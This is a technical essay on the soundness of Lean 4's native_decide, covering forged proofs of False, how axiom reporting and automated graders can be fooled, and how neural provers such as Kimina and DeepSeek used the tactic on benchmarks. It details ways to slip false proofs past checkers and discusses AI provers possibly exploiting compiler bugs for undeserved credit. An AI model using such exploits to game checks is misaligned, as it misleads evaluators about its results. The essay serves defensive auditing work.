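Olšák defined a "lazy" number as either zero or one more than another lazy number, which the program computes only when needed. He then used a partial function to define a lazy number that is always one more than another copy of itself. A program can subtract 1 from it any number of times without reaching zero. Let big be the ordinary natural number that corresponds to this lazy number. To test whether big is greater than 1,000, the compiled program subtracts 1 from the lazy number 1,000 times, finds that the result is still not zero, and returns true. In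 the same way, native_decide can prove that big is greater than any particular number, given enough time and memory.

In the logic, big is still a natural number, so some number is larger than it. This isn't a contradiction, because a proof can contain only finitely many of these comparisons, and big may be larger than all the numbers in them. Hanson compared the situation to ordinary arithmetic with an extra constant c and infinitely many axioms saying that c is greater than 0, greater than 1 and so on. These axioms prove nothing new about statements that don't mention c. But no ordinary number satisfies all of them, so any model of the whole system must contain a "nonstandard" number larger than every ordinary one.

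Carneiro thought an ordinary number was enough. One can interpret a partial function as recursing a fixed number of times, and choose a number greater than the depth any real computation has reached. Such a number exists because computers have limits. Olšák preferred a theory that did not depend on hardware limits, but both considered the results consistent.

Kyle Miller wasn't sure it was impossible to prove False from big. Carneiro had tried by comparing memory addresses. If removing a layer from big had returned the same object, the program would have treated big and big − 1 as equal, contrary to the logic. The attempt failed because Lean creates a new object each time. Carneiro thought this was mostly luck, so a later optimization could allow the contradiction.

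### Restricting native_decide

Meiburg's mode without implemented_by would reject the `flag` example, but not a version that uses extern and export. He had looked through the library and found only a few functions with implemented_by that he could reasonably see appearing in a theorem, so he expected the ban to affect few proofs. Extending it to extern would affect many more, because Lean's compiled arithmetic on natural numbers relies on extern. After Wieser pointed out the trick with export, Meiburg said he wanted a way to trust Lean's compiler and core library but not his own code.

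In the thread that Hernández opened, Zwarich suggested something similar: native_decide would allow overrides from the core library by default and require an extra option for any others. This rule would keep arithmetic fast and stop several known exploits, including the `flag` example, the trick with export and Liu's use of Shrink. It would also stop Wieser's csimp example if it covered csimp rules. But it would not have stopped Arnez's counter program, the misuse of withPtrEq or the array and string errors, because all of these use code that comes with Lean. It wouldn't catch Irving's bug either, because that bug involved no user override.

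In December 2025, Tomas Skrivan proposed a stricter version in GasStationManager's thread. It would ban partial functions and allow `implemented_by` only for selected functions that support numbers, arrays and similar basic types. That would rule out Olšák's `big` as well. The developers would then have a limited list of replacements to test or verify, although the array error shows that even basic functions need careful checking.

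Arnez said he would define a compiler bug as anything that lets native_decide prove False under otherwise sound conditions. A restricted mode would make this definition useful, because a proof of False could no longer be the user's fault. Zwarich already wanted to fix the known bugs in native_decide, starting with those that people were likely to run into when using reinforcement learning with Mathlib. He gave lower priority to bugs that only a deliberate attacker would exploit.

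### A verified compiler or a separate evaluator

Two projects have verified realistic compilers. CompCert compiles C to assembly and has a proof, checked in Rocq, that the assembly behaves as the C program specifies. CakeML compiles a functional language in the ML family, and its correctness proof extends to machine code. The certificate checker cake_lpr relies on CakeML for its guarantee. Both proofs cover only the code that the compiler translates. Functions written in another language need separate verification, so a verified Lean compiler would still leave the extern functions to check.

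Carneiro said in May 2025 that foundational trust in executable programs would take something like CakeML or CompCert, and that this was "not in lean's future". Lean4lean would have to prove that the compiled code matches the kernel's version of a program, and Carneiro described a further obstacle to this in Meiburg's thread. The compiler applies csimp rules without keeping track of which ones it used. Even with a perfect model of the intermediate code, lean4lean couldn't reconstruct the proof that the two versions are equal, because that proof may depend on axioms that Lean no longer has on record.

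A verifier also needs an exact statement of what the compiler should do. Olšák said he knew of no specification that translates `native_decide` into axioms, and that such a specification would have to define at least what casts and numbers like `big` mean. In Hernández's thread, Carneiro suggested proving that the compiler can safely discard types. Zwarich asked whether such a proof would even determine which extra axioms are compatible with compiled code.

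When GasStationManager asked about pure functions that do no I/O, Carneiro replied that one could in principle verify that part of the language. He knew of no obvious counterexamples apart from those people had already given, but he said this was quite different from having a strategy for the verification.

Böving objected to verifying the main compiler because of the work of maintaining the proofs. His own redesign of input-output actions, for example, changed how compiled functions receive their arguments and broke existing C code that connects to Lean. A correctness proof for the compiler would probably have needed repairs too. Moreira-Rosa suggested that native_decide could instead turn each run into an ordinary proof, which later compiler changes wouldn't affect. Wang expected such proofs to be huge, like the traces that Böving had ruled out.

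A separate evaluator, the alternative Böving considered more realistic, would avoid much of this maintenance. Shreyas Srinivas had earlier raised a similar idea with Joachim Breitner, a second Lean kernel that is faster and less trusted than the first but doesn't include the whole compiler. Rocq's bytecode evaluator is a precedent, although it is part of Rocq's kernel. A Lean evaluator could leave out input and output, partial functions and user overrides, and developers could keep it stable while improving the main compiler. It would still need fast built-in arithmetic and array operations to handle large certificates, and someone would have to prove that these match their definitions.

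## Telling a sound use from a false one after the fact

Lean has no verified compiler, and nobody has built the separate evaluator that Böving had in mind. Anyone who receives a finished proof therefore has to judge its compiled runs from the stored file and Lean's reports about it. Sometimes a maintainer does this for one doubtful theorem, but more often a script does it for thousands of attempts by a neural prover, and nobody reads the results. Both rely on `#print axioms`, which provided little useful information for most of Lean 4's history.

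### One name for every run

`three_divisors` is a correct count. The equation about 64-bit numbers comes from `bv_decide`, whose checker has a kernel-checked correctness proof. `contradiction` proves `False` because the override on `flag` gives a wrong result. Up to Lean 4.28, `#print axioms` listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` for all three. That axiom is a general statement about any two Booleans, so it doesn't identify the program that ran. An auditor could find the program only in the proof term, which might belong to a lemma several files away.

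Even honest authors found this a nuisance. In the 2025 thread that Carneiro opened, Shreyas Srinivas compared it with Veil, a verification tool. When an outside solver has checked a theorem, Veil by default inserts the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. Finding out where each `sorry` came from then takes extra work in a large project. Srinivas wanted to separate the runs a particular tool had generated from those he had written himself and planned to remove.

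Carneiro first suggested giving `bv_decide` its own axiom. Henrik Böving replied that anyone else could use that axiom too, and Carneiro agreed that it would help only if nobody was trying to cheat. He then posted the file in which `bv_decide` appeared to prove False. It showed that an author can restrict an override to one part of a file, so that Lean applies it only while compiling a program. The stored file then contains the compiled code but no record of the override. When Böving later proposed that `#print axioms` also print the program behind each run, Carneiro answered that he had designed the file to defeat that kind of inspection as well.

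An auditor who accepts a run because `bv_decide` produced it has to know that it did. According to Carneiro, the auditor can't tell this from the program itself, and so must trust that nobody tampered with the session in which Lean built the file. That puts the elaborator back in the trusted code base, although the point of having a kernel was to keep it out.

Evaluating the program in Carneiro's file with Lean's kernel would have exposed his forgery. By its definition, the program reduces to false in a couple of steps, so the kernel can refute the claimed result immediately. A more careful forger would pick a program that the kernel can't finish evaluating. Honest authors use `native_decide` for exactly such programs, so this test works best on the proofs that least needed compiled code.

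### How the reporting developed

Carneiro had already proposed better reporting in February 2022, in the thread that Cheval opened. He wanted Lean to collect every override that a run could reach. Leonardo de Moura thought this would be good but not enough, because a reader would still have to trust the compiler, and he asked who was going to audit the compiler. He wrote that he deeply regretted adding `reduceBool`, because the user he added it for never used it. In his "disaster scenario", someone proves a really important result in Lean, but only because of a bug in the compiler or runtime. He said that Lean would eventually track overrides, including csimp rules, but that this was a low priority.

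Carneiro didn't consider the feature a mistake. He argued for degrees of trust, with people saying openly what they rely on, and suggested that Mathlib could keep theorems that use the feature in a clearly marked folder. This depends on accurate reports of what each proof relies on, but in October 2023 his random-byte proof showed that a direct call to `reduceBool` left no entry in the axiom list.

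Carneiro said the easy fix was to declare `reduceBool` itself an axiom. Kim Morrison replied that this wouldn't quite work, because `reduceBool` had to remain computable. Morrison's pull request 2654 instead made the definition of `reduceBool` refer to `Lean.trustCompiler`, the marker axiom introduced in Lean 4.2.0-rc2. In earlier versions, checking the axiom list cannot catch a proof that calls `reduceBool` directly.

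Before Lean 4.23, `#print axioms` could omit the new marker, Lean.trustCompiler, from the list for a `native_decide` theorem. The command checked the theorem's proof and everything the proof mentioned, but not what an axiom's own statement mentioned. For an ordinary `native_decide` proof, it recorded Lean.ofReduceBool and stopped before reaching `reduceBool`, whose definition contains the marker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0 (2025-09-15)* (2025) describes this bug and its fix, pull request 8842. Carneiro's printout from May 2025 shows the omission, with Lean.ofReduceBool as the only axiom listed.

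A person who knew both names was unaffected, but a script that searched only for Lean.trustCompiler could have accepted every ordinary use of the tactic. This mistake would have been easy to make because The Lean Language Reference, in its account of versions up to 4.28, presents Lean.trustCompiler as the name under which all runs of compiled code show up.

There was also a third name, Lean.ofReduceNat, the counterpart of Lean.ofReduceBool for natural numbers. Inoue (2025), in *where is `Lean.ofReduceNat` used?*, had never seen it in a printout, and nobody in the thread could point to a proof that needed it. Carneiro wanted to remove it. A tactic can instead run the function to get a number, then use Lean.ofReduceBool to prove that the function equals that number. Until Lean's developers removed Lean.ofReduceNat, anyone listing forbidden axioms had to remember to include it, even though honest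 authors never used it.

### What changed in Lean 4.29

On February 3, 2026, Breitner announced a new design, described in request for comments 12216 and implemented in pull request 12217. It shipped in Lean 4.29.0 on March 27, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026) summarizes it as one axiom per native computation.

According to Lean's documentation, `native_decide` and `bv_decide` now both use a function called `nativeEqTrue`. A tactic calls it with a Boolean expression e with no free variables, the tactic's own name and, optionally, a source location. The function compiles e and runs it. If the result is true, it adds an axiom stating e = true and returns that axiom as the proof. Otherwise it adds nothing, and the tactic gets no proof. The kernel no longer calls the compiled code and receives the axiom as it would one typed in by a user.

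Breitner showed what this does to the output of `#print axioms` for `bv_axiomCheck`, a small theorem proved by `bv_decide`:

| Design | Standard axioms listed | Listed because of the compiled run |
|---|---|---|
| Old | all three | `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| New | all three | `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` |

The new name contains the name of the theorem where the run took place, the marker `_native` and the tactic. Robin Arnez had the idea of linking the name to the line that caused the run. If a later theorem in another file uses `bv_axiomCheck`, the same name appears in that theorem's list. Srinivas could therefore sort a project's runs by origin, which solves the problem he had described, at least when authors are honest.

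An auditor can also read the claim made in each run. For the forged proof in `flag_native`, the axiom states that testing whether `flag` equals true gives true. Lean prints the definition of `flag` as false, so the auditor can see that the claim is wrong without knowing that anyone attached an override. The axiom list now leads directly to this information, which in the old design was somewhere in the proof term.

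Few runs are this easy to judge. The equality behind a large `bv_decide` proof states that a checking program returns true for a particular formula and a certificate that may be gigabytes long. The auditor can see which program ran but can't tell from the axiom whether the answer is right. In the Fermat file from Trail of Bits, the mistake was in a core string function whose definition looks sensible. An auditor who reads the axioms one at a time can also miss a conflict between them. Each of the axioms behind Szeider's withdrawn hexagon theorem looked acceptable alone, but they couldn't all be true together.

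Morrison asked Breitner whether each generated axiom could come with a short explanation, which for `bv_decide` would identify the code users have to trust. Eric Wieser worried that a proof with many axioms would fill the stored files with copies of the same text, so he suggested defining a special type for `bv_decide` axioms and attaching the explanation to it once. Breitner thought both ideas worth considering. Either would help a reader who meets such an axiom for the first time, though it wouldn't provide evidence that the equality the axiom asserts is true.

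### Rerunning the computation

To get such evidence, an auditor has to check the equality itself. If the kernel evaluates the Boolean to true, or someone proves the equality another way, the native axiom is no longer needed. If the kernel gets false, the proof is worthless. If neither attempt succeeds, the auditor can copy the statement into a new file that imports only trusted libraries and rerun `native_decide`, provided the statement uses only definitions from those libraries, as `three_divisors` does. This removes any override the original author attached, including one that left no trace.

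A rerun of this kind would catch Carneiro's trick but not the array error, the string error or Irving's wrong subtraction, because a clean copy of the same Lean version contains the same faulty code. To catch those, the auditor would need a different version of Lean or a different implementation of the program.

Lean's developers recently faced the same difficulty with a single program. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, has a proof of consistency, but that the compiler and runtime used to build it may still contain bugs. Joachim Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and the tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against compiler mistakes.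 This effort makes sense for a kernel, which checks everyone's proofs, and might make sense for `bv_decide`'s checker, which many people use. It would almost never make sense for a test written for one theorem.

De Moura also writes that the developers want to verify parts of Lean's compiler. In 2022 he called verifying the compiler infeasible for the time being.

### After the old machinery was gone

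From Lean 4.29 to 4.34, `native_decide` and `bv_decide` produced native axioms, while `Lean.ofReduceBool` and its relatives were deprecated but could still be called directly. Lean 4.35 removed the deprecated declarations. A compiled result can now enter a proof only as an axiom with its own statement, and the kernel no longer has a rule that runs external code.

Up to Lean 4.28, lean4checker rejected every `native_decide` proof, as the Equational Theories Project found out by accident. Since the redesign in 4.29, a checker no longer has any compiled code to run, so one that only replays the stored declarations can accept these proofs. Carneiro had warned in 2023 that a lean4checker run without errors was not enough, because the program didn't show which axioms a proof used. For `native_decide` proofs, that warning became important only with the redesign.

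The same applies to `lake check`, a command introduced in Lean 4.35. It exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel, or with all the kernels that ship with Lean if the user adds `--paranoid`. Even if every kernel accepts the proof, that is no evidence that its native axioms are true.

### Names, forbidden axioms and permitted axioms

Most people who grade proofs automatically want a rule that reliably detects compiled runs, so that they can reject those proofs or set them aside without investigating each run. The simplest rule is to search the file for the word `native_decide`.

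Carneiro's random-byte proof calls `reduceBool` and never uses `native_decide`. In May 2025, Jason Rute took it as a reminder that banning particular tactics, for instance by matching text patterns, is the wrong approach. A text search for `native_decide` also misses honest authors who write `decide +native`, call `bv_decide`, or use a package such as LeanCert, whose tactics rely on compiled runs internally. The search also rejects harmless files in which the word appears only in a comment. In Rothgang's thread about a linter for Mathlib, Damiano Testa raised the same doubt and asked whether the linter should warn about the axiom instead.

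A filter can reject a proof if the printout of its axioms includes any on a forbidden list, or if it includes any that aren't on a permitted list.

| Filter | Up to Lean 4.28 | Lean 4.29 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Search the text for native_decide | misses decide +native, bv_decide and direct use of Lean.ofReduceBool | misses decide +native, bv_decide and direct calls to nativeEqTrue |
| Forbid Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.ofReduceNat and Lean.trustCompiler | catches all compiled runs from 4.2 on | misses the native axioms |
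| Permit only the three standard axioms | catches all compiled runs from 4.2 on | catches all compiled runs |

A list of forbidden axioms fails without warning. If a script looks for `Lean.ofReduceBool` and its project moves from Lean 4.28 to 4.29, the script still runs without error, but it now accepts every `native_decide` proof. The Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.30 still gave `Lean.trustCompiler` as the sign of a compiled run, although the tactics had stopped producing it one release earlier. Adding the pattern `_native` repairs the list for now, but the list still won't catch a false axiom that an author has declared under an ordinary name, like the one in LeanCert.

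A permitted list needs no such maintenance, because a new kind of axiom fails the check until somebody decides to admit it. If the list is slightly too short or too long, people can notice and discuss it, as they did when Hanson asked about Mathlib's nanoda configuration. The entry for Lean.trustCompiler looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless. Nobody would have a reason to ask about an entry missing from a forbidden list.

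The new names also let a checker make exceptions. Since October 2026, AXLE, a service for checking Lean proofs, has had an option to permit the axioms that `bv_decide` generates, according to Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026). The option is off by default and works only for Lean 4.29 and later. It would have been pointless in earlier versions, because permitting the axiom `bv_decide` used would have permitted every other compiled run too.

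Comparing names isn't enough for an exception like this, because `nativeEqTrue` takes the tactic's name from whatever code calls it. A malicious tactic could pass in `bv_decide` and get an axiom that looks right. The filter could also check that the statement is about the checker that ships with Lean. But an override might have changed what the compiler ran without leaving a trace, so for untrusted proofs the filter would have to rerun the computation in a clean file.

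A filter also has to read the right part of the output. Since July 2026, AXLE's `check` tool has reported disallowed axioms as warnings, and its `okay` field shows only whether the file compiled. Theorems that use those axioms appear in a separate list, so a script that reads only `okay` would count them as successes.

### Benchmarks that stay on an old version

A benchmark of formal problems usually stays on one version of Lean and Mathlib, because a newer version can break its statements or the proofs people have already submitted. It therefore keeps that version's way of reporting axioms, while online advice describes the current one. A grader who reads today's manual and rejects every axiom with `_native` in its name will miss every use of `native_decide` on Lean 4.28 or earlier. Permitting only the three standard axioms works on both older and newer versions.

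If a benchmark ran on a Lean version before 4.29 and accepted every proof that relied on compiled code, nobody can later use the recorded axiom lists to tell `bv_decide` proofs from counts and forgeries. That requires the proofs themselves, so it's worth storing them with the scores.

For a time, `#print axioms` didn't work in files that use Lean's module system, until Lean 4.30 restored it, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference. A grader on an affected version has to treat a missing report as a failed check, not as an empty list of axioms.

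Old versions of Lean also keep their old bugs. Irving's subtraction error is still present in Lean 4.25.0-rc2, and a model using that version can exploit it to prove a false equation. A strict list of permitted axioms blocks this proof because it depends on a compiled run. The list doesn't block proofs that exploit the kernel bugs of summer 2026, which need no extra axiom. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) concludes that people who check proofs with independent kernels need current versions of all of them. AXLE dropped Lean 4.32.0 and later 4.33.0 because of kernel bugs and replaced them with patched releases. According to both changelog entries, the bugs also affect all earlier versions, but AXLE removed only the one release each time.

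## What neural provers have done with native_decide, and how benchmarks count it

Most of the public evidence on how neural provers use native_decide comes from miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 validation and 244 test problems drawn from competitions. Developers usually quote the score on the test set. In 2025 the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover published the miniF2F proofs behind their scores, so outsiders could list the axioms each proof depends on. Eleven of Kimina's proofs rely on compiled code, and none of DeepSeek's do.

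### Eleven proofs in Kimina's release

Kimina-Prover is a joint project of the AI company Moonshot and the non-profit Numina. On May 26, 2025, GasStationManager reported in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions used native_decide. GasStationManager found them while testing SafeVerify, a checker GasStationManager wrote. SafeVerify compares a submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and raises an error if the proof needs any axiom beyond the three standard ones. All the other Kimina solutions passed.

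GasStationManager then asked o3, an OpenAI model, what one of the eleven calls was for. The call computed the size of a small set, much like the count of numbers with three divisors.

In *ProofGate*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu found the same number in a larger audit. For each proof, their software lists the axioms, searches for banned tactics, looks for counterexamples to the statement, and estimates how well the formal statement matches the original problem. It then combines the results of these four checks into a single score.

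The audit judges axioms by two standards. The looser trusted base allows the compiler axioms, and the strict one doesn't.

| Released miniF2F proofs | Audited | Pass with compiler axioms allowed | Pass the strict base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, test and validation | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B, test | 197 | 197 | 186 |

The eleven Kimina proofs that fail the strict base are exactly the ones that use native_decide.

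These are probably the same eleven proofs that GasStationManager found. Bolton Bailey (2025) opened the *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* on July 10, more than six weeks after GasStationManager's count. But an earlier preview of the model also had 72 billion parameters, and its developers reported a score of 80.7 percent on the test set, or 197 of 244 problems. If both audits used the preview's proofs, their agreement confirms the count but provides no evidence about the July model.

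Yang and colleagues also wanted to audit a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, but the files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) fills part of this gap with newly generated proofs. The study tested three provers on four benchmarks in Lean 4.15.0 and ran #print axioms on every successful proof. It found no sorryAx, the axiom that stands in for a missing proof, in the proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model. But native_decide doesn't use sorryAx, so this result doesn't show how often the two models' proofs relied on compiled code.

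### DeepSeek's clean record

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread opened by Jiang (2025), David Xu counted 439 proofs in DeepSeek's release, 217 for test problems and 222 for validation problems. That is one more than the ProofGate audit covers. The extra one is almost certainly a faulty validation proof that DeepSeek's checks accepted because of a bug in the apply? tactic. The user RexWang had already found that the other 438 passed an axiom check in Lean 4.9.0.

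ProofGate's perfect result for DeepSeek therefore seems to leave out the one proof that people already knew was wrong. The omission doesn't affect DeepSeek's reported test score of 88.9 percent, which is based on the 217 test proofs.

DeepSeek's release also includes a proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1000 have three divisors, the theorem that native_decide proves with a single word. The model's longer proof counts the primes up to 31, shows that their squares are below 1000 and have three divisors, and connects this count to the set in the problem. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms. Checking it in Lean 4.9.0 took minutes and about 17.8 gigabytes of memory, and the check didn't finish on Xu's 16-gigabyte laptop.

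GasStationManager showed this proof to o3 and Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean, and both wrongly judged it invalid. They followed the argument about primes but had trouble with the chained tactics. This error is a reason not to rely too heavily on o3's account of the Kimina call, although the size of a small set is easy to check by other means.

Nothing in the thread suggests that DeepSeek banned native_decide. Huajian Xin said that the checks for version 1.5, the previous model, relied on Lean's warning messages, and that V2 should use the same mechanism. Such a check would have accepted proofs that use native_decide. DeepSeek may have discouraged the tactic some other way, or the model may have learned to finish computations with rfl and similar tactics instead.

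### The effect on a score

If every released Kimina proof counts, the score on the test set is 197/244, or 80.7 percent. The kernel-only rule excludes the eleven proofs that use native_decide, which lowers the score by 4.5 percentage points to 186/244, or 76.2 percent.

The true loss could be smaller. The 80.7 percent score counts a problem as solved if any of up to 8,192 attempts succeeds, but the release contains only one proof per solved problem. Some of the eleven problems may therefore have had another successful attempt that didn't use native_decide. The kernel can also often check small counts itself, and GasStationManager's subagent later replaced the native_decide calls it worked on in a few of Kimina's solutions. The other 186 proofs remain valid, so this model's score can't fall below 76.2 percent under the strict rule.

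This limit applies only to the model as its developers trained it. If they had rejected native_decide from the start, they would have ended up with a different model, and the released proofs can't show whether it would have solved more problems or fewer.

The strict rule widens DeepSeek's lead over the other prover on the test set from 20 problems to 31. This comparison is fairer than most because, according to Thomas Zhu, DeepSeek used Numina's version of miniF2F with three revisions.

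Many other comparisons are less reliable. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't say which they used. Their automatic checks proved 13 defects in an early 488-problem Lean 4 version, but only one in Kimina's 244-problem version.

Yang and colleagues also estimated that 15.2 percent of the DeepSeek test items they checked had a formal statement that didn't match the original problem. The estimate is rough because it comes from a language model that measures how similar two texts are, but it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert judgment. If it is about right, mismatched statements, which an axiom check can't detect, affect more problems than native_decide does.

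### CombiBench, Aristotle and Claude

When GasStationManager reported the eleven proofs, Justin Asher replied that Jason Rute had mentioned something similar about CombiBench, and that native_decide seemed somewhat common in the Kimina models. CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems. Such problems often involve counting arrangements of some kind, and when the number of cases is fixed and finite, native_decide can simply count them.

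It is hard to tell how much this affected CombiBench scores. In the thread announcing the benchmark (Liu, 2025), Joseph Myers couldn't find the solutions behind the leaderboard and asked for access to them. Junqi Liu answered that the paper printed most of the seven solved problems. *CombiBench* later reported, in its ICML 2026 version, that the best models solved 48 percent. Since each problem is worth one percentage point, five proofs by native_decide would change a score here more than Kimina's eleven do on miniF2F.

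The evidence for two other systems, Harmonic's prover Aristotle and Claude Opus 4.5, comes from the discussion in which GasStationManager presented the replacement tool. The discussion includes no count of the native_decide calls in Aristotle's Olympiad solutions and no example from Claude. GasStationManager's remark that AI systems mostly used the tactic for small base cases fits the one Kimina call that somebody has described in detail.

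The number of such calls is weak evidence of how much a system needs native_decide. Aristotle and Claude may have used it because it was short and Lean accepted it, even where decide would have worked. To measure the need, someone would have to run the same system on the same problems with native_decide forbidden.

### What the benchmarks require

miniF2F is a collection of statements without a single official checker, so each research group decides which proofs to accept. A report of "80.7 percent on miniF2F" therefore doesn't tell the reader whether compiled runs count. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list native_decide among the loopholes that can invalidate an evaluation, and recommend that evaluators forbid it or restrict it carefully.

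They also recommend publishing unsolved problems with Lean's `proof_wanted` keyword instead of `sorry`, so that a prover can't cite an unproved statement as a fact. They say this also prevents the use of `native_decide`, but that holds only for the problem file, which contains no proof. A prover still has to submit a proof, which can use `native_decide` unless the evaluation rejects it.

CombiBench checks solutions with the Kimina Lean Server. In the DeepSeek thread, Marco Dos Santos posted the server's result for a faulty proof. The result had three fields, which showed whether Lean reported an error, whether the proof was valid without `sorry`, and whether it was valid with `sorry`. A successful native_decide proof has no error and no `sorry`, so it is valid by these fields.

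PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition for university students. When DeepSeek announced 49 solutions in April 2025, George Tsoukalas asked the company for the proofs so he could validate them before adding the model to the leaderboard. Rute urged him to use an external checker. In Lean versions of that time, lean4checker would have rejected any native_decide proof.

Vals AI's *ProofBench*, which uses problems from university textbooks and qualifying exams, requires a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. Lean also accepts proofs that use native_decide, so this requirement alone doesn't determine whether the benchmark counts them.

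Some newer evaluations use an official program to decide whether a proof counts. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which classifies algebraic laws, counts a result only if an official judge with its own list of permitted axioms has accepted the submitted source. The software that found the proof also reports whether the result is valid, but that report is not enough for the result to count.

Lean-eval, a leaderboard of hard formalization problems run by Lean's developers, has the clearest rule. A solution must be correct and pass comparator, according to Lean's introduction to the benchmark. Lean's sample configuration for comparator permits only the three standard axioms, and lean-eval uses the same list. The benchmark runs on Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0-rc2, according to Lean's package page. In these versions, a run of compiled code appears as a native axiom, so comparator rejects the proof.

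Submitters can't relax this rule. According to Lean's submission instructions, the evaluation copies only the submitted proof files into a clean workspace and ignores all other files, including modified build settings.

| Benchmark | Condition for a solved problem | Does a native_decide proof count? |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | each research group sets its own | depends on the group |
| CombiBench | the Kimina Lean Server finds no error and no sorry | yes, by the server's verdict |
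| PutnamBench | the maintainer validates the proof | depends on the validation |
| ProofBench | the Lean proof checker accepts the proof | the condition doesn't rule it out |
| lean-eval | comparator accepts the proof | no |

Provers have still solved hard problems under the strict rule. In November 2026, Axiom Prover was first in Lean's ranking, with 264 problems solved. One of them is the theorem that there are 230 space groups, the possible symmetry types of a three-dimensional crystal. This looks like the kind of finite classification where compiled code might help, but the rule allows such code only in the search for a proof.

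A rule that allows only the three standard axioms rejects every solution, including correct ones, when the problem statement itself depends on another axiom. Rute (2025) noted that some CombiBench problems contained axioms, and wanted a checker that reports which axioms each declaration uses. The checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues later found no axioms in CombiBench but flagged 199 uses of an axiom or `sorry` in ProverBench, a benchmark from DeepSeek. A prover could cite such an unproved statement instead of proving anything.

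### Axioms in formal proofs published in 2026

In two large 2026 projects that relied on AI agents, the developers explicitly excluded proofs that trust compiled code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) formalizes a result about what someone can verify by questioning parties who share quantum entanglement. Language-model agents wrote all of the Lean code. The main theorem, checked in Lean 4.31.0, depends only on the three standard axioms, and 68 automatic tests confirm the same for selected declarations.

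The team also used comparator to check that the theorem matched a separate copy of its statement. People then read that statement and every definition it depends on to make sure the theorem means what the original paper says.

*An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (2026) checks 62 main theorems after every change and rejects any that use compiled evaluation. This rule constrained how the project represented numbers. Lean has no general algorithm for deciding whether two real numbers are equal, so decide can't settle equations between matrices of reals. The numbers in the finite-group facts all have the form a + b√2, with a and b rational. Two such numbers are equal exactly when their a's and b's agree, which a program can test. Representing the numbers this way let the kernel verify all the finite-group facts with ordinary decide.

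*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* applies the strictest check, rejecting any constant with `_native` in its name, any use of `sorryAx`, and any other axiom outside the standard three. The computation is split into 3,204 pieces, and checking the final theorem alone would catch compiled evaluation in any piece it depends on.

Other formalizations use compiled runs and disclose them. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) lists 1,215 native axioms besides the three standard ones. The native axioms cover finite checks on integers and polynomials, and ordinary Lean proofs connect those checks to the inequality over the real numbers. Readers can also check the certificates with two separate Python programs, which don't rely on Lean's compiler.

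*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), about finite fields, reports only four axioms beyond the standard three. Two are earlier published results that the project assumes without proof. The other two account for everything that 25 compiled checkers contribute. They are apparently the old compiler axioms, since the paper mentions a deprecation and says that the project stays on a fixed version of Lean.

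The raw number for the Vasc proof is hundreds of times larger than the one for the Morgan-Mullen proof mostly because the redesign in Lean 4.29 changed how Lean counts compiled runs, so it doesn't mean that the Vasc proof requires hundreds of times more trust. The two assumed theorems are a different risk, because they could be false even if the compiler were perfect.

An axiom list can also omit details about the compiled program. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has, uses one native axiom if the certificate is part of the Lean file and two if the program reads it from a separate file. For speed, the tool uses a precompiled checker. According to its documentation, Lean doesn't test whether this checker matches the definitions the kernel uses when it loads the checker. The same is true of bv_decide.

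A paper can disclose its axioms and still describe the risk poorly. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* acknowledges that a bug in Lean's code generator could invalidate all 145 of its native_decide proofs, but adds that nobody has reported such a bug in practice. Irving had already found two bugs in the compilation of 64-bit arithmetic, though the claim may hold for the rational arithmetic that the study uses. The paper also calls native_decide the standard approach in the Lean community for computations over finite structures, which is hard to reconcile with Mathlib's ban on it.

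All these papers discuss their axioms. Papers that never mention axioms may well also include proofs that rely on compiled code, so this group is probably more careful than average.

### No published case of a false theorem

Nobody appears to have published a case of a neural prover using native_decide to prove a false statement. The uses people have described are small, legitimate computations.

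Provers have received undeserved credit in other ways. DeepSeek's models produced three faulty proofs with apply?, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also mention that Aristotle solved problem 124 on a list of problems by Paul Erdős in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. The proof was correct, but the formal statement was faulty.

Mistakes in benchmarks provide an accidental test for cheating. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems whose formal statements had proven defects and were unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek's model solved three and Kimina's solved two. A model with a reliable way to prove False could have solved all 20 defective versions, provided the evaluation accepted the exploit. The models' failure to solve any is some evidence that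 neither had one, though a test of two fairly small models on 20 problems could easily miss an exploit that works only occasionally.

The public record also consists mostly of finished proofs. A prover in training makes a huge number of attempts that its developers never publish, and an exploit would probably appear in those attempts first. By 2026 AI systems were helping people find bugs in Lean's kernel, so provers might also find bugs in the compiler.

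Looking only for false theorems would miss some exploits, because most benchmark statements are true and a prover could also derive those from a proof of False. Such a proof would look like any other success, and it would pass the ProofGate audit's looser axiom check if it used only the compiler axioms. To detect it, someone would have to read the proof or find another one that the kernel can check.

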